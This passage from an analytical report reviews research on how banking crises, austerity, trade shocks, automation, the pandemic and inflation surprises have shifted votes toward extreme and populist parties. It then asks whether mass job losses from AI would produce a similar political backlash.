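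Critics pointed out that the cuts largely spared pensioners, who were the most likely to vote Leave. Fetzer replied that about 35 of Leave's 52 percentage points came from lifelong opponents of the European Union, and that austerity mattered among the remaining 17. The political scientist Robert Ford objected that in 2014 UKIP did best among voters who thought the cuts had not gone far enough. Fetzer found in the same data that about half of UKIP's voters thought the cuts had gone too far, while only 6% wanted them to go much further, compared with 1.6% of other voters. UKIP's supporters therefore did not generally like austerity, though they were a little more tolerant of it than other voters.

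Fetzer also argues that austerity may have led to the referendum being held at all. In 2015 many former Liberal Democrat voters in areas with heavy cuts switched to UKIP. This helped the Conservatives win an outright majority, so their leader, David Cameron, had to keep his promise of a referendum, which he might have dropped in a coalition. If so, fairly small shifts in votes had a very large effect that average vote shares would not show.

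The German cuts of 1930 to 1932 were harsher. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) examines about a thousand districts and a hundred cities over the four national elections between 1930 and 1933. Local voters had not chosen the cuts, which hurt cities more if they had relied more on money from the central government. The study uses this earlier reliance to predict each city's loss, which helps separate the effect of the cuts from that of local politics. It also compares neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, which shared a local economy but had different state budgets.

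The Nazis won more votes in places with more austerity. For each standard deviation of extra austerity (the typical distance of a place from the average), their vote was higher by a quarter to a half of a standard deviation. Where health spending fell more, mortality was higher and the Nazis gained more, which suggests that people were reacting to hardship and not just to the idea of cuts.

According to Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, the poorest and the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists, while people slightly better off, who had more to lose from tax rises and cuts, seemed to favour the Nazis. At the start, only the Nazis, and to some extent the Communists, campaigned against the cuts. The Social Democrats often helped Brüning, and the main nationalist party split over his first decree. Hitler published a pamphlet against Brüning's last decree and predicted that the decree would help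 his party win.

Austerity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Nazi vote rose sharply before the cuts had had much time to hurt anyone. It went from under 3% in 1928 to 18.3% in September 1930, only two months after Brüning's first package. Voters may have been rejecting the policy in advance, as some historians believe. Austerity more convincingly explains the later rise, to 38% by mid-1932.

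Research on many countries suggests that the British and German results are not isolated. *The Political Costs of Austerity*, by Ricardo Duque Gabriel, Mathias Klein and Ana Sofia Pessoa, covers more than 200 elections in European regions. It estimates the effect of spending cuts made mainly to reduce deficits by comparing regions that national cuts affected to different degrees. A cut of 1% in a region's public spending raised the vote share of extreme parties by about 3 points. That effect can hold only for small cuts, since cuts on the British scale would otherwise imply a swing of nearly 70 points. More relevant here, the paper also finds that recessions caused by austerity damaged trust in politics more than other recessions did.

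Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied unrest instead of votes in *Austerity and Anarchy*, which covers Europe from 1919 to 2008. They found more riots, demonstrations, strikes and political violence when governments cut spending, even after accounting for the state of the economy. The link was weaker in countries where the law placed firmer limits on what the government could do. It is a correlation, though, and a government that cuts spending may also be unpopular for other reasons.

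Fetzer cites studies by Alberto Alesina and colleagues, and by Eric Arias and David Stasavage, that used national data and found little or no evidence that austerity hurts governments politically. The different results may mean that cuts lose a government little support on average but a great deal among the people they hurt.

### Lost trust

Voters who no longer believe that officials are competent or honest have less reason to choose parties with experience of government. In *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, Yann Algan, Sergei Guriev, Elias Papaioannou and Evgenia Passari tested this idea by comparing regions across Europe before and after 2008. Where unemployment rose by one percentage point more, the vote for populist and other anti-establishment parties rose by roughly one point more. Trust in national and European political institutions also fell, while people's trust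 in one another barely changed. Unemployment also had little effect on attitudes to immigrants.

Unemployment might rise and trust might fall for a common reason, such as bad local government. To isolate the unemployment caused by the crash, Algan and colleagues predicted it from the size of each region's construction industry before the crisis, because building had boomed on cheap credit and collapsed when the credit stopped. The populist vote still rose with this predicted unemployment. This is good evidence that job losses from a credit bust push voters towards populists. It is weaker evidence that falling trust was the reason, because the job losses lowered trust and changed votes at the same time, and the change in votes may not have depended on the fall in trust.

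The evidence on distrust from other studies is mixed. Fetzer found that British people who lost benefits became more cynical about politicians, even after he allowed for changes in their party preferences. In Hungary, by contrast, voting patterns fit a demand for debt relief better than a general loss of faith. Ordinary recessions may also have lasting effects on trust. Funke and colleagues cite work by Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo which found that people who grew up during recessions are more likely to distrust political institutions. If so, distrust alone cannot explain why voters react more strongly to banking crises.

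### A ready scapegoat

A crash makes people angry, but someone has to persuade them whom to blame. In July 1931 Danatbank, one of Germany's largest banks, failed. Its chairman, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda used him as proof that Jewish financiers were ruining the country. *Financial crises and political radicalization*, by Sebastian Doerr, Stefan Gissler, José-Luis Peydró and Hans-Joachim Voth, connects this propaganda with the Nazis' larger gains in places that relied on the bank.

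An earlier version of their study compares Danatbank with Dresdner Bank, another of the country's largest, which failed in the same crisis. Local firms and incomes suffered in places that relied on either bank, but only dependence on Danatbank strongly predicted votes for the Nazis. If lost income had been the whole explanation, both failures should have had similar political effects. Doerr and colleagues also found changes beyond voting. In places that the crisis hit harder, marriages between Jews and non-Jews became less common, and attacks on synagogues and deportations were more frequent after 1933.

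This is strong evidence that a scapegoat can magnify the political effect of a financial shock, though anti-Semitism was already widespread in Germany and a large party was ready to exploit it. A far-right party does not always need an ethnic scapegoat. Hungary's Jobbik used openly racist language about the Roma minority, but Gyöngyösi and Verner found that foreign-currency debt had much the same effect on the far-right vote after they allowed for the size of the local Roma population.

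### Which explanations hold up

The best causal evidence concerns debt, austerity and scapegoating. For each, researchers compared people or places whose losses differed for reasons largely unconnected with their politics. The evidence linking job losses to populist voting is nearly as good, but it does not show that lost trust connects the two. Blame is a plausible cause and fits several national patterns, but nobody has isolated its effect in the same way.

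None of these studies directly tests why banking crises have a larger effect than other recessions. They compare people and places within a single crisis, or regions with larger and smaller cuts. An explanation needs a mechanism that moves voters and is also more common after banking crises. Debt fits best, since mass default and disputes over who should pay are typical of banking crises but much rarer in a slump that follows an oil shock. Austerity can follow any recession, but it is probably more likely when a government has had to rescue its banks. A determined party can always find a scapegoat, although a failed bank with a well-known chairman is easier to blame.

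Comparisons within a country also miss anything that affects everyone equally. If a bailout angered all Hungarians equally, Gyöngyösi and Verner could not detect the effect by comparing postal areas. Such anger may explain part of the 11-point rise in the areas with the fewest foreign-currency loans. Blame could therefore matter more than the lack of direct evidence suggests.

Much of the damage depended on what governments did after the crash. Hungary could have helped foreign-currency borrowers before the 2010 election. Britain protected state pensions while freezing most working-age benefits, and could have shared the cuts differently. Brüning had less freedom because Germany could no longer borrow abroad, but he also hoped that visible suffering would persuade other countries to end Germany's First World War reparations. The average rise in the far-right vote after past crises therefore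 partly reflects how governments usually responded, and a government that responded differently might see a smaller or larger rise.

### When a shock radicalises voters

The evidence suggests that a shock is more likely to radicalise voters under the following conditions. No case shows that all of them are necessary, and the second has the least direct evidence.

- **People lose something they had planned around**, such as an affordable mortgage or a benefit that paid part of the rent.
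- **They believe that somebody caused the loss or could have prevented it**, and can say who.
- **The government leaves them to bear it**, or adds to it with cuts, while it protects banks or other groups.
- **The hardship lasts**, as it did before the extreme right's gains between the wars.
- **An outsider party takes up their cause before the mainstream parties do.** Whether voters move left or right depends partly on which party gets there first.
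- **Older prejudices or grievances are there to exploit**, as anti-Semitism was in Germany.

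## Did trade shocks and automation have the same effect?

Someone who loses a job to imports or to a robot is in much the same position as someone who loses it to AI, because the banks stay open and the economy as a whole may keep growing. A political backlash apparently does not need a financial crash. Regions that faced more Chinese imports shifted to the right in the United States and Western Europe, and Europeans more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right (these studies' term for much the same parties that the crisis literature calls the far right). But the measured shifts in votes are mostly small, and the party that gained was not the same everywhere.

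### How researchers isolate the cause

A town that loses its factories differs from its neighbours in other ways too. It may be older or poorer, or its voters may have been leaving their old party for years. To account for this, researchers calculate the job losses a town could have expected, given the industries it had before the shock, instead of starting from its actual losses.

The China shock was the loss of manufacturing jobs in rich countries after imports from China surged in the 1990s and 2000s. It suits this method because it hit some industries far harder than others. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2017), Colantone and Stanig show that China's share of Western Europe's textile imports rose from under 4% in 1989 to 17% in 2006, while its share of food imports rose only from 0.7% to about 1.4%. Two towns with the same number of factory workers therefore faced very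 different shocks if one had long made textiles and the other food.

For the United States, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*, define a local area's exposure to Chinese imports as:

exposure = Σ (L_k / L) × ΔM_k / (Y_k + M_k − X_k)

L_k / L is the share of local workers in industry k at the start of the period, and ΔM_k is the growth in American imports from China in that industry. The last bracket is the size of the American market for the industry's products, measured as domestic output plus imports minus exports. The sum covers every industry. Suppose 10% of an area's workers make furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 5% of the American furniture market. If no other local industry faces new Chinese competition, the area's exposure is 0.5 percentage points. The average rise in exposure between 2002 and 2010 was 0.71 points.

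Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more of everything, which would help American factories too. To remove this effect, Autor and colleagues looked at what eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, bought from China. If all of them bought more Chinese furniture in the same years, the cause was probably in China, which was reforming its economy and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They then used only the part of the American increase that these countries' purchases predicted. Colantone and Stanig used the same method for Europe, with American imports as the predictor.

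The method still assumes that cloth towns would otherwise have voted like biscuit towns. Nobody can test this directly, so researchers control for other local characteristics, such as the total share of manufacturing jobs, and check whether the result holds. Like the studies of debt and austerity, the method also misses any effect that is the same everywhere.

### Small changes in votes, large changes in Congress

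Autor and colleagues found that, between 2002 and 2010, the probability of electing a conservative Republican rose 14.6 percentage points more in a congressional district at the 75th percentile of trade exposure than in one at the 25th. They counted Republicans as conservative if they were to the right of the party's 2002 median. Moderate Democrats lost the most, with losses equal to about half of the conservative gain by 2010 and 86% of it by 2016.

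The effect on presidential votes was much smaller. A similar gap in exposure raised the Republican share by about 0.9 points between 2000 and 2008 and by about one point between 2000 and 2016, though neither estimate quite meets the usual standard of statistical significance. The estimates also depend on which local characteristics the calculation holds constant. For each extra point of exposure, the estimated gain by 2008 ranges from 1.5 to 5.6 points. The 0.9-point figure comes from the calculation that holds the most characteristics constant, which gives a gain of 1.6 points per point of exposure.

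Across all districts, the China shock barely changed the Republican share of the vote for Congress, and in some years it reduced it. This is compatible with a 14.6-point change in who wins because Republicans gained votes mainly in competitive districts, where a few thousand could change the winner. Democrats gained some votes in districts that were already safe.

This evidence fills part of a gap in the banking-crisis data, which count the US far-right vote as zero in every year. Autor and colleagues could see changes within the two parties. They also found that people in exposed areas watched relatively more of the conservative channel Fox News, and that campaign donations there shifted from moderate donors to both strongly liberal and strongly conservative ones.

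The direction in which an area moved seems to have depended on its racial makeup. In counties where most residents were non-Hispanic whites, conservative Republicans gained, though the estimates are only marginally significant. In the other counties, a similar gap in exposure made a liberal Democrat 21.5 points more likely to win by 2016, almost entirely at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way makes false positives more likely.

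In a companion note, the same team estimated that if the China shock had been half as large, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and she would have become president. The calculation assumes that Chinese imports affected the election only through local votes for the two parties. That is a strong assumption, since the shock had already changed who sat in Congress.

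An earlier trade shock was also followed by a shift toward Republicans. *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism* (Rodrik, 2020) describes a study by Jiwon Choi and colleagues of NAFTA, the 1990s free-trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The counties most exposed to Mexican competition, mainly in the upper South, had tended to vote Democratic. They lost many jobs after the agreement and by 2000 had turned heavily Republican. By contrast, Yi Che and colleagues found that exposure to Chinese trade seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008. Autor and colleagues reply that Che's team studied an earlier period and mixed elections with and without a sitting president on the ballot.

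### The China shock in Western Europe

Colantone and Stanig studied 76 elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007, before the banking crisis. For each region, they estimated the growth in Chinese imports per worker over the two years before an election. Growth was about €50 per worker higher in a region at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. That difference raised the radical right's vote share by about 0.7 percentage points, at a time when these parties averaged 5%.

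The gain is well below the two to five points that Funke and colleagues estimate for the far right after a banking crisis, but it comes from comparing regions within a country, while theirs comes from comparing a whole country before and after. Without the correction for local demand, the estimated effect of imports falls to about a third of its size. A likely reason is that a thriving region buys more Chinese goods and is also more content with its government, which hides some of the imports' effect.

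In survey data on about 60,000 people, workers in services and the public sector reacted to a regional import shock about as strongly as everyone else, even though Chinese factories could not take their jobs. Only students seemed unaffected. Colantone and Stanig conclude that people vote on what is happening to their community as well as to themselves. If so, the number of people who lose work understates the number who may change their vote.

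They also offer a theory of why voters moved to the right. People who lose from trade can ask for compensation, such as generous benefits, or for restriction, such as tariffs. For decades European governments offered compensation. But once companies could easily move their money abroad, governments found it harder to raise the taxes to pay for it, and voters stopped believing they would be compensated. Radical-right parties offered tariffs instead, often with lower taxes and a smaller welfare state. The theory fits party manifestos, but the election results alone cannot confirm it.

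The kind of work that imports replace also seems to matter. IZA World of Labor's *Populism and the skill-content of globalization* summarises research on 55 countries and about 660 elections over 60 years. It reports that support for right-wing populists rose when a country imported more goods that rely on low-skilled labour and fell when it imported more technology-intensive goods.

### Robots and redundancies

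The effects of robots are harder to study person by person, because a welder whose job went to a robot may now drive a taxi, and a survey would record an occupation that no industrial robot threatens. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) therefore estimated the work each person would probably have done before automation, from their characteristics and the local jobs of the time. They combined this with a score for how easily machines can do each occupation and the pace at which the person's country was installing robots.

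People with higher exposure on this measure were more likely to support the radical right. The link remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. More exposed people also reported worse economic conditions, were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. These attitudes resemble the loss of trust that followed the 2008 crisis.

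An earlier version of the research, which Rodrik discusses, covers 14 countries from 1993 to 2016. Over that longer period, robots still moved votes to the right, but the effect of Chinese imports was small and indistinguishable from zero. The import effect reappeared when the researchers looked only at the years before the financial crisis. The political effect of imports in Europe therefore seems to have weakened once the import surge had passed, or other shocks may have hidden it.

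*Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in areas more exposed to robots, even allowing for trade. It calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. A smaller China shock would have given her the same three states. Trump won each of them by less than one percentage point, so almost any cause that shifted a point of the vote could be called decisive there. The calculations therefore reflect how close the election was more than how strong either cause was.

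Sirus Dehdari studied layoffs in Sweden, whatever their cause, by matching layoff notices to local election results. For each notice given to a low-skilled worker born in Sweden, the radical-right Sweden Democrats gained between 0.17 and 0.45 votes, a large response given that most workers eventually recover from a layoff. The effect was stronger where more low-skilled immigrants lived, and other parties that opposed the European Union or globalisation did not gain. Dehdari infers that people who feared for their jobs worried more about competition from immigrants than about globalisation.

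Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, whose work Rodrik also summarises, studied the same party. In 2006 Sweden reformed its benefits and labour market in ways that widened the gap between people with secure jobs and people without them, and the financial crisis then added to the insecurity. The Sweden Democrats did better in places where more people had lost from either change. Unlike Dehdari, Dal Bó's team found no direct link between the number of local immigrants and the party's support. They did find that the reforms moved voters who already opposed immigration towards the party, which suggests that insecurity led people to vote on an attitude they already held.

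### Foreign competition provokes more than machines do

Rodrik and Rafael Di Tella ran an online experiment in the United States that kept a threatened job loss the same and varied its cause. Participants read what looked like a newspaper story about a factory that might close, with 900 jobs at risk. The reason given was automation for some participants, and for others a fall in demand, bad management, or a move of production to France or Cambodia. The researchers then asked whether the government should act, and how.

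Automation raised support for import protection by about five percentage points, even though tariffs do not prevent automation. The increase was more than twice as large when the jobs were moving to France and four times as large when they were moving to Cambodia. In both offshoring cases, fewer people wanted to compensate the workers. The extra reaction to Cambodia came mainly from Trump supporters. Rodrik reads this as a sign of cultural distance, since a purely economic view would favour the poorer country. When bad management caused the job losses, people wanted help for the workers but not import protection.

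The experiment measures opinions about an invented factory, and real voters seldom know exactly why a plant closed. Its result still fits a wider pattern. Autor and colleagues note that technology disrupted prosperous cities as well as factory towns, whereas Chinese imports hit particular manufacturing areas hard. Voters could see who had lost from trade and could name a foreign rival. The damage from technology was more spread out, which gave politicians less to campaign on and may help explain why automation has featured less in election campaigns than trade.

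Robots hurt mainstream parties even though they were less salient than trade. Colantone, quoted by Bocconi University on the robot research, says that people who lose from globalisation and from automation vote in similar ways. He is more hopeful about automation because import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots tend to thrive, so a government could tax their gains to help the people who lose. A government could do the same with AI if it produced Hall's jobless prosperity, but voters in the robot studies moved right even though there were gains to tax.

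### Threshing machines and free silver

Machines caused unrest long before robots existed. In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers earned much of their winter income by threshing grain by hand. From 1830 they broke threshing machines and burned farm property across the countryside, often after sending letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2020) uses old newspaper advertisements to identify which parishes had the machines. Parishes with heavy soil, which suits wheat, were more likely to adopt them, so the paper uses soil type to separate the effect of the machines from that of local discontent.

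"Rage Against the Machines," a study of England's Swing riots of the early 1830s, found that threshing machines were an important cause of the riots. The machines caused less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poorer.

The labourers had no vote, so their anger affected Parliament only indirectly. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies close to the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament widened the electorate the following year. The riots helped bring about this change, but it mainly benefited others, since most labourers still could not vote and it did nothing about threshing machines.

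American farmers in the 1890s could vote, and they formed a party. Crop prices were falling in the South and West, and many farmers were deep in debt. The People's Party, whose members first made "populist" a common word, blamed the gold standard, which limited the money supply by tying the dollar to gold. One of the party's main demands was free silver, the unlimited minting of silver coins, which would have raised prices and made debts easier to repay. William Jennings Bryan ran for president on this demand in 1896 and lost.

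These populists attacked bankers and, as Rodrik notes, wanted lower tariffs, which they saw as a tax on ordinary people that benefited north-eastern industry. They proposed a progressive income tax instead. Their ideas lasted longer than their party. Income tax became permanent after a constitutional amendment in 1913, and Franklin Roosevelt took the country off the gold standard in 1933. In Rodrik's account, their grievance was debt and low prices, which makes the episode more like Hungary's foreign-currency loans than the Swing riots. It is weak evidence about machines, but it shows that an economic shock can produce populists who want freer trade.

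### How much of populism do these shocks explain?

*The Populist Backlash Against Globalization* (Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues, 2024) collects 36 studies that used designs like these to test whether economic insecurity causes populism. The studies cover austerity, debt and bank failures as well as imports and automation. All 36 found a link, and several estimated that economic shocks accounted for about a third of the recent surge in populist voting. Of the 144 separate estimates, 96 were positive and statistically significant, 41 were not significant, and seven were negative and significant.

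Such agreement is suspicious because journals prefer positive results and researchers may not write up other results. Scheiring and colleagues therefore checked whether less precise estimates showed stronger effects, a common sign of publication bias. They put every estimate on one scale by calculating a partial correlation, r = t / √(t² + n − 1), where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and n is the number of observations. The average was 0.058, and it fell to 0.016 after they corrected for bias.

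Cutting the "one third" by the same proportion would be wrong, because r doesn't measure how much a shock changed the vote. A t-statistic of 2 in a study with 10,000 observations gives r = 0.02 whether the shock moved the vote by 0.1 or 10 percentage points. The correction shows that the published studies exaggerate the effect, but not by how many votes.

Stats and Society's sceptical newsletter article *Does economic hardship really explain populism* reports that only 28 of the 47 estimates for import competition, and 24 of the 42 for labour-market insecurity, were positive and significant. Austerity had a more consistent effect, which supports the earlier evidence that spending cuts matter. But an estimate that misses statistical significance does not prove there was no effect, and some of the other estimates come from particular groups or places. For example, one study found that imports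 raised populism inside the eurozone and lowered it in other European countries.

The political scientist Yotam Margalit makes a more basic objection in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019). He argues that economists confuse an effect large enough to decide an election with one that explains why populists have so many voters. Suppose a party rises from 9% to 12% of the vote and job losses account for a third of the rise. That one point might put the party into government, but job losses would not explain the other 11. He thinks that most populist support has cultural sources, above all opposition to immigration, and that economic worries explain little of that opposition.

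Rodrik accepts the distinction but considers the change in the vote more important to explain. He argues that culture changes too slowly to account for a sudden rise. In his own analysis of a 2016 American survey, hostility to racial equality distinguished Trump's voters from other people, but worry about personal finances did not. Financial worry did distinguish the 154 people in the survey who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and then for Trump. That link disappeared once Rodrik also took account of views on trade, immigration and banks, and he does not claim that it shows cause.

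Margalit also suggests that causation can run backwards, since people who dislike social change may become gloomier about the economy. This is a serious problem for surveys that ask people how they feel, but a much smaller one for the trade and robot studies, because American voters' attitudes did not cause the growth of Chinese manufacturing. For forecasting, the two positions are compatible, since a shock to jobs can suddenly add a few points to support that already existed for other reasons.

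Studies of people who lose out also overlook the people who gain. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and compared industries by how much they invested in digital technology. As their industries digitised, workers with middle or high levels of education earned more. They also became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government. The votes of these "ordinary winners", as the researchers call them, partly offset those of the losers. A technology that helps many workers a little may therefore strengthen mainstream parties even as it drives some people to the extremes.

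### The same losses, different parties

Voters can choose only among the parties on the ballot. In Italy, people in areas hit by trade had been voting for the radical right, but the anti-establishment Five Star Movement took many of those votes once it appeared, according to work by Mauro Caselli and colleagues that Scheiring's team reviewed. Caselli's team also found that Chinese imports no longer had a significant effect on the Italian far right after 2008. Funke and colleagues classify Five Star as far left, so votes from the same angry people would count as a shift to the right in one decade and to the left in the next.

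In the United States, Democrats benefited from the discontent of people hurt by trade in presidential elections before 2012, and Republicans have benefited from it since. Leonardo Baccini and Stephen Weymouth found that in 2016, white voters in areas that had lost manufacturing jobs moved towards Trump, while non-white voters there moved towards the Democrats.

Researchers may also have found mostly right-wing reactions because they mostly looked for them. Of the estimates that Scheiring and colleagues collected, 100 concern right-wing populism and only 15 left-wing populism. Of the right-wing estimates, 65% were positive and significant, compared with 40% of the left-wing ones. This supports a tilt to the right, but the evidence on left-wing populism is limited.

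In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig told PsyPost he suspects the tilt also stems from the decline of trade unions, which once gave workers in trouble a reason to vote for the left. His team was collecting data on union membership by industry and region to test the idea. In Sweden, Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians from the Sweden Democrats were more likely than those of other parties to have had insecure jobs, or none. The researchers think this may be why the party, rather than the left, won over people in the same position.

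## Where does the comparison with a financial crisis fail?

A banking crisis makes a whole country poorer, while AI could make it richer and still put many people out of work. AI job losses could also last longer than a crisis, have a more obvious culprit, come with more warning and leave governments with more money for relief. Some of these differences are reasons to expect a weaker backlash than past crises caused, and others a stronger one.

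### Growth without jobs

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, Hall bases the idea of jobless prosperity on AI companies' own predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs and leave 10–20% of the workforce unemployed. The same companies expect the economy to boom. If both happened, Hall argues, voters would be furious at missing out on the boom, whereas in a slump they are anxious.

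Hall also expects a settlement to be harder to reach. Roosevelt's New Deal was possible partly because the Depression hurt the financial elite as well as farmers and the unemployed. In jobless prosperity, the owners of the technology would get richer while other people lost their jobs, which would presumably give the owners less reason to compromise. Hall finds no large-scale precedent for this in modern America. The China shock had the same features but was much smaller. The closest match is the Industrial Revolution, and the political adjustment to it took most of a century.

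American figures for 2026 partly fit the description. Axios reported in November that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, helped by investment in AI. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income. According to the International Business Times, that puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year before.

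The comparison fails on joblessness, because unemployment is only 4%. The labour force shrank by a million over the year, which could hide some job losses, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. But retirement and lower immigration would shrink it too. Labour's share of income can also fall without anyone losing a job to software, if profits grow faster than pay.

Hall points out that estimates of how unemployment affects elections come from periods when unemployment rose while output fell. They may not apply to an economy in which unemployment and output both rise.

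### Lasting losses, named companies and early warnings

Most people who lose work in a recession eventually find another job, often a similar one, but people whose occupation AI has taken over might not. In the Chicago Booth essay, Raghuram Rajan and Akhil Rajan describe how the losses could spread. Office workers would first apply for related jobs that AI could not yet do, and then for work as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which would push down wages in those jobs. Some would retrain as plumbers or machinists and add to the competition in those trades.

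Hardship from AI job losses would last, which points to a stronger backlash, since between the wars the extreme right gained from long economic declines, not from one or two bad years. Far-right gains after financial crises faded within about ten years, but this is a poor guide to AI job losses because economies had usually recovered by then, whereas an occupation that AI had taken over would still be gone.

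Voters could also name the companies responsible for AI job losses, because a few well-known firms with very rich founders make the leading AI systems. Having somebody to blame for a loss is one of the conditions under which earlier shocks radicalised voters, so this too points to a stronger backlash. In Rodrik and Di Tella's experiment, however, automation provoked a much weaker demand for protection than moving the same jobs abroad did, so a domestic software company may attract less anger than a foreign factory.

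Banking crises take most voters by surprise, but AI executives have warned of job losses in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published proposals for sharing the gains from AI, though Hall doubts that these will satisfy anyone. Early warning gives governments time to prepare, which should weaken a backlash. But governments that do nothing lose their best excuse, that they didn't see the losses coming, and voters seem to react more harshly to slumps they think someone could have prevented.

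Few economists believe the warnings. Hall cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which economists expected American unemployment of about 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. A government that planned for 6% would be badly prepared for 10–20%.

### Would there be money to compensate the losers?

Austerity helped push voters to the extremes after past crises. In jobless prosperity, national income would be higher than before, so a government could in principle fully compensate everyone who lost out and still have money left. This is the best reason to expect a weaker backlash, but it depends on whether the government can collect the money and send it to the right people.

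The US government raises much of its revenue from taxes on wages. When income moves from employees to shareholders, it collects less in payroll and income taxes unless it changes the law. Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a fictional account of an AI crisis by a small investment research firm, describes federal revenue as "essentially a tax on human time" and imagines receipts 12% below official projections just as millions of people need help.

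Governments would also start with large debts. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that rising public debt around the world is leaving governments less able to respond to future shocks. Interest rates on government bonds are near their highest in two decades in several rich countries. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls deficit cuts "overdue". A government could therefore end up imposing austerity during an AI boom.

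The Rajans doubt that the money would reach the right people. Nobody can reliably tell a worker displaced by AI from one who lost a job because the employer was doing badly or because they were bad at the work, and past help for people hurt by trade worked poorly. Governments could avoid the problem by paying generous benefits to everyone out of work, but employers would then have to offer higher wages to attract staff, and the Rajans expect they would create fewer jobs.

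### 2020: jobs lost, incomes replaced

In a banking crisis, people usually lose jobs and income together, which makes it hard to tell which loss affects how they vote. In the pandemic, governments replaced much of the income that workers would have lost. American employers cut about 22 million jobs in two months, far more than in the slump of 2008 to 2010, and unemployment rose from 3.5% to nearly 15%. Congress sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. As a result, many low-paid workers who lost their jobs received more than their old wage. European governments mostly paid employers to keep their staff. Britain's scheme covered 80% of wages, up to £2,500 a month.

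Voters rallied to their governments at first. Damien Bol and colleagues compared western Europeans surveyed just before their country's lockdown with others surveyed just after it began. Lockdown raised trust in government, satisfaction with democracy and support for the party of the prime minister or president. In New Zealand, the governing Labour Party went from 37% of the vote in 2017 to 50% in October 2020. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) slipped from 12.6% in 2017 to 10.3% in 2021.

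There were exceptions. Donald Trump, a populist in office, lost the presidency in 2020, though his share of the vote was slightly larger than in 2016. In the Netherlands, radical-right parties together won about 18% of the vote in March 2021, up from about 15% four years earlier. One of them had campaigned against lockdowns.

The pandemic shows that mass unemployment does not automatically drive voters to the extremes within a year or two. It is weaker evidence that replacing lost incomes prevented that shift. Governments were fighting a disease, which may have caused the same rallying that Funke and colleagues found after non-financial disasters, and most people sent home expected to return to their jobs. People whose occupations AI had taken over would not expect that, even if the government replaced their income.

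### 2021 to 2023: jobs kept, pay eroded

In the next shock, most people kept their jobs, but prices rose faster than their pay. *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes* (Federle, Mohr and Schularick, 2024) examined 365 elections in 18 rich countries between 1948 and 2023. It used many of the same party classifications as the banking-crisis data, which Schularick also worked on. It found that unexpected inflation raises the combined vote of far-left, far-right and populist parties about as much as a banking crisis does.

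Federle and colleagues define an inflation surprise as actual inflation minus the forecast from a year earlier. If forecasters expected 2% and prices rose by 8%, the surprise is 6 percentage points. They added up the surprises between one election and the next, leaving out election years, and related the total to the change in the radical vote. They controlled for actual inflation and growth, banking crises, lasting differences between countries, and anything that affected all countries in the same year.

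A surprise of 10 points raised the radical vote by about 1.7 percentage points, or 15%. In the same calculation, a banking crisis raised it by about 1.6 points, less than half of the 3.8 points that Funke and colleagues estimated for the far right alone since 1950. The newer estimate is probably lower partly because many crises began in the same few years, above all 2007 and 2008, and the newer calculation removes whatever the countries had in common.

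The effect of an inflation surprise may depend on wages. The Kiel Institute's *Inflation shocks strengthen extremist and populist parties in elections* reports that a 10-point surprise added 2.8 points to the radical vote when real wages (pay adjusted for prices) had grown more slowly than was usual for the country. When wages kept up, it added 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise enough that the gap between them could be chance. Each point of surprise was also associated with about 8% more demonstrations when wages lagged, and with no reliable change otherwise.

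American evidence supports the emphasis on wages. *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?* compared counties within the same state between 2021 and 2024 and found that falling real wages predicted Republican results, while higher inflation itself did not.

The 18-country study does not isolate the effect of the 2021 to 2023 inflation. Inflation was unexpectedly high in almost every rich country at once, and the method removes changes that countries share, so the estimate depends heavily on differences between countries and on older episodes such as the 1970s. The implied effect is also modest. Federle told the German science news service idw that three years of surprises in inflation and growth had probably added about 2 points to support for Germany's radical parties on the left and right. The AfD's vote share alone rose from 10.3% in 2021 to 20.8% in February 2025.

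The inflation record suggests that AI could cause a backlash without mass unemployment. Even in a severe slump, only a minority of workers lose their jobs, whereas falling real pay affects nearly every household. AI could raise real pay by making goods and services cheaper, or lower it if displaced workers crowded into other occupations, as the Rajans describe. The wages of people who keep their jobs may therefore matter as much to the forecast as the number of people who lose theirs.

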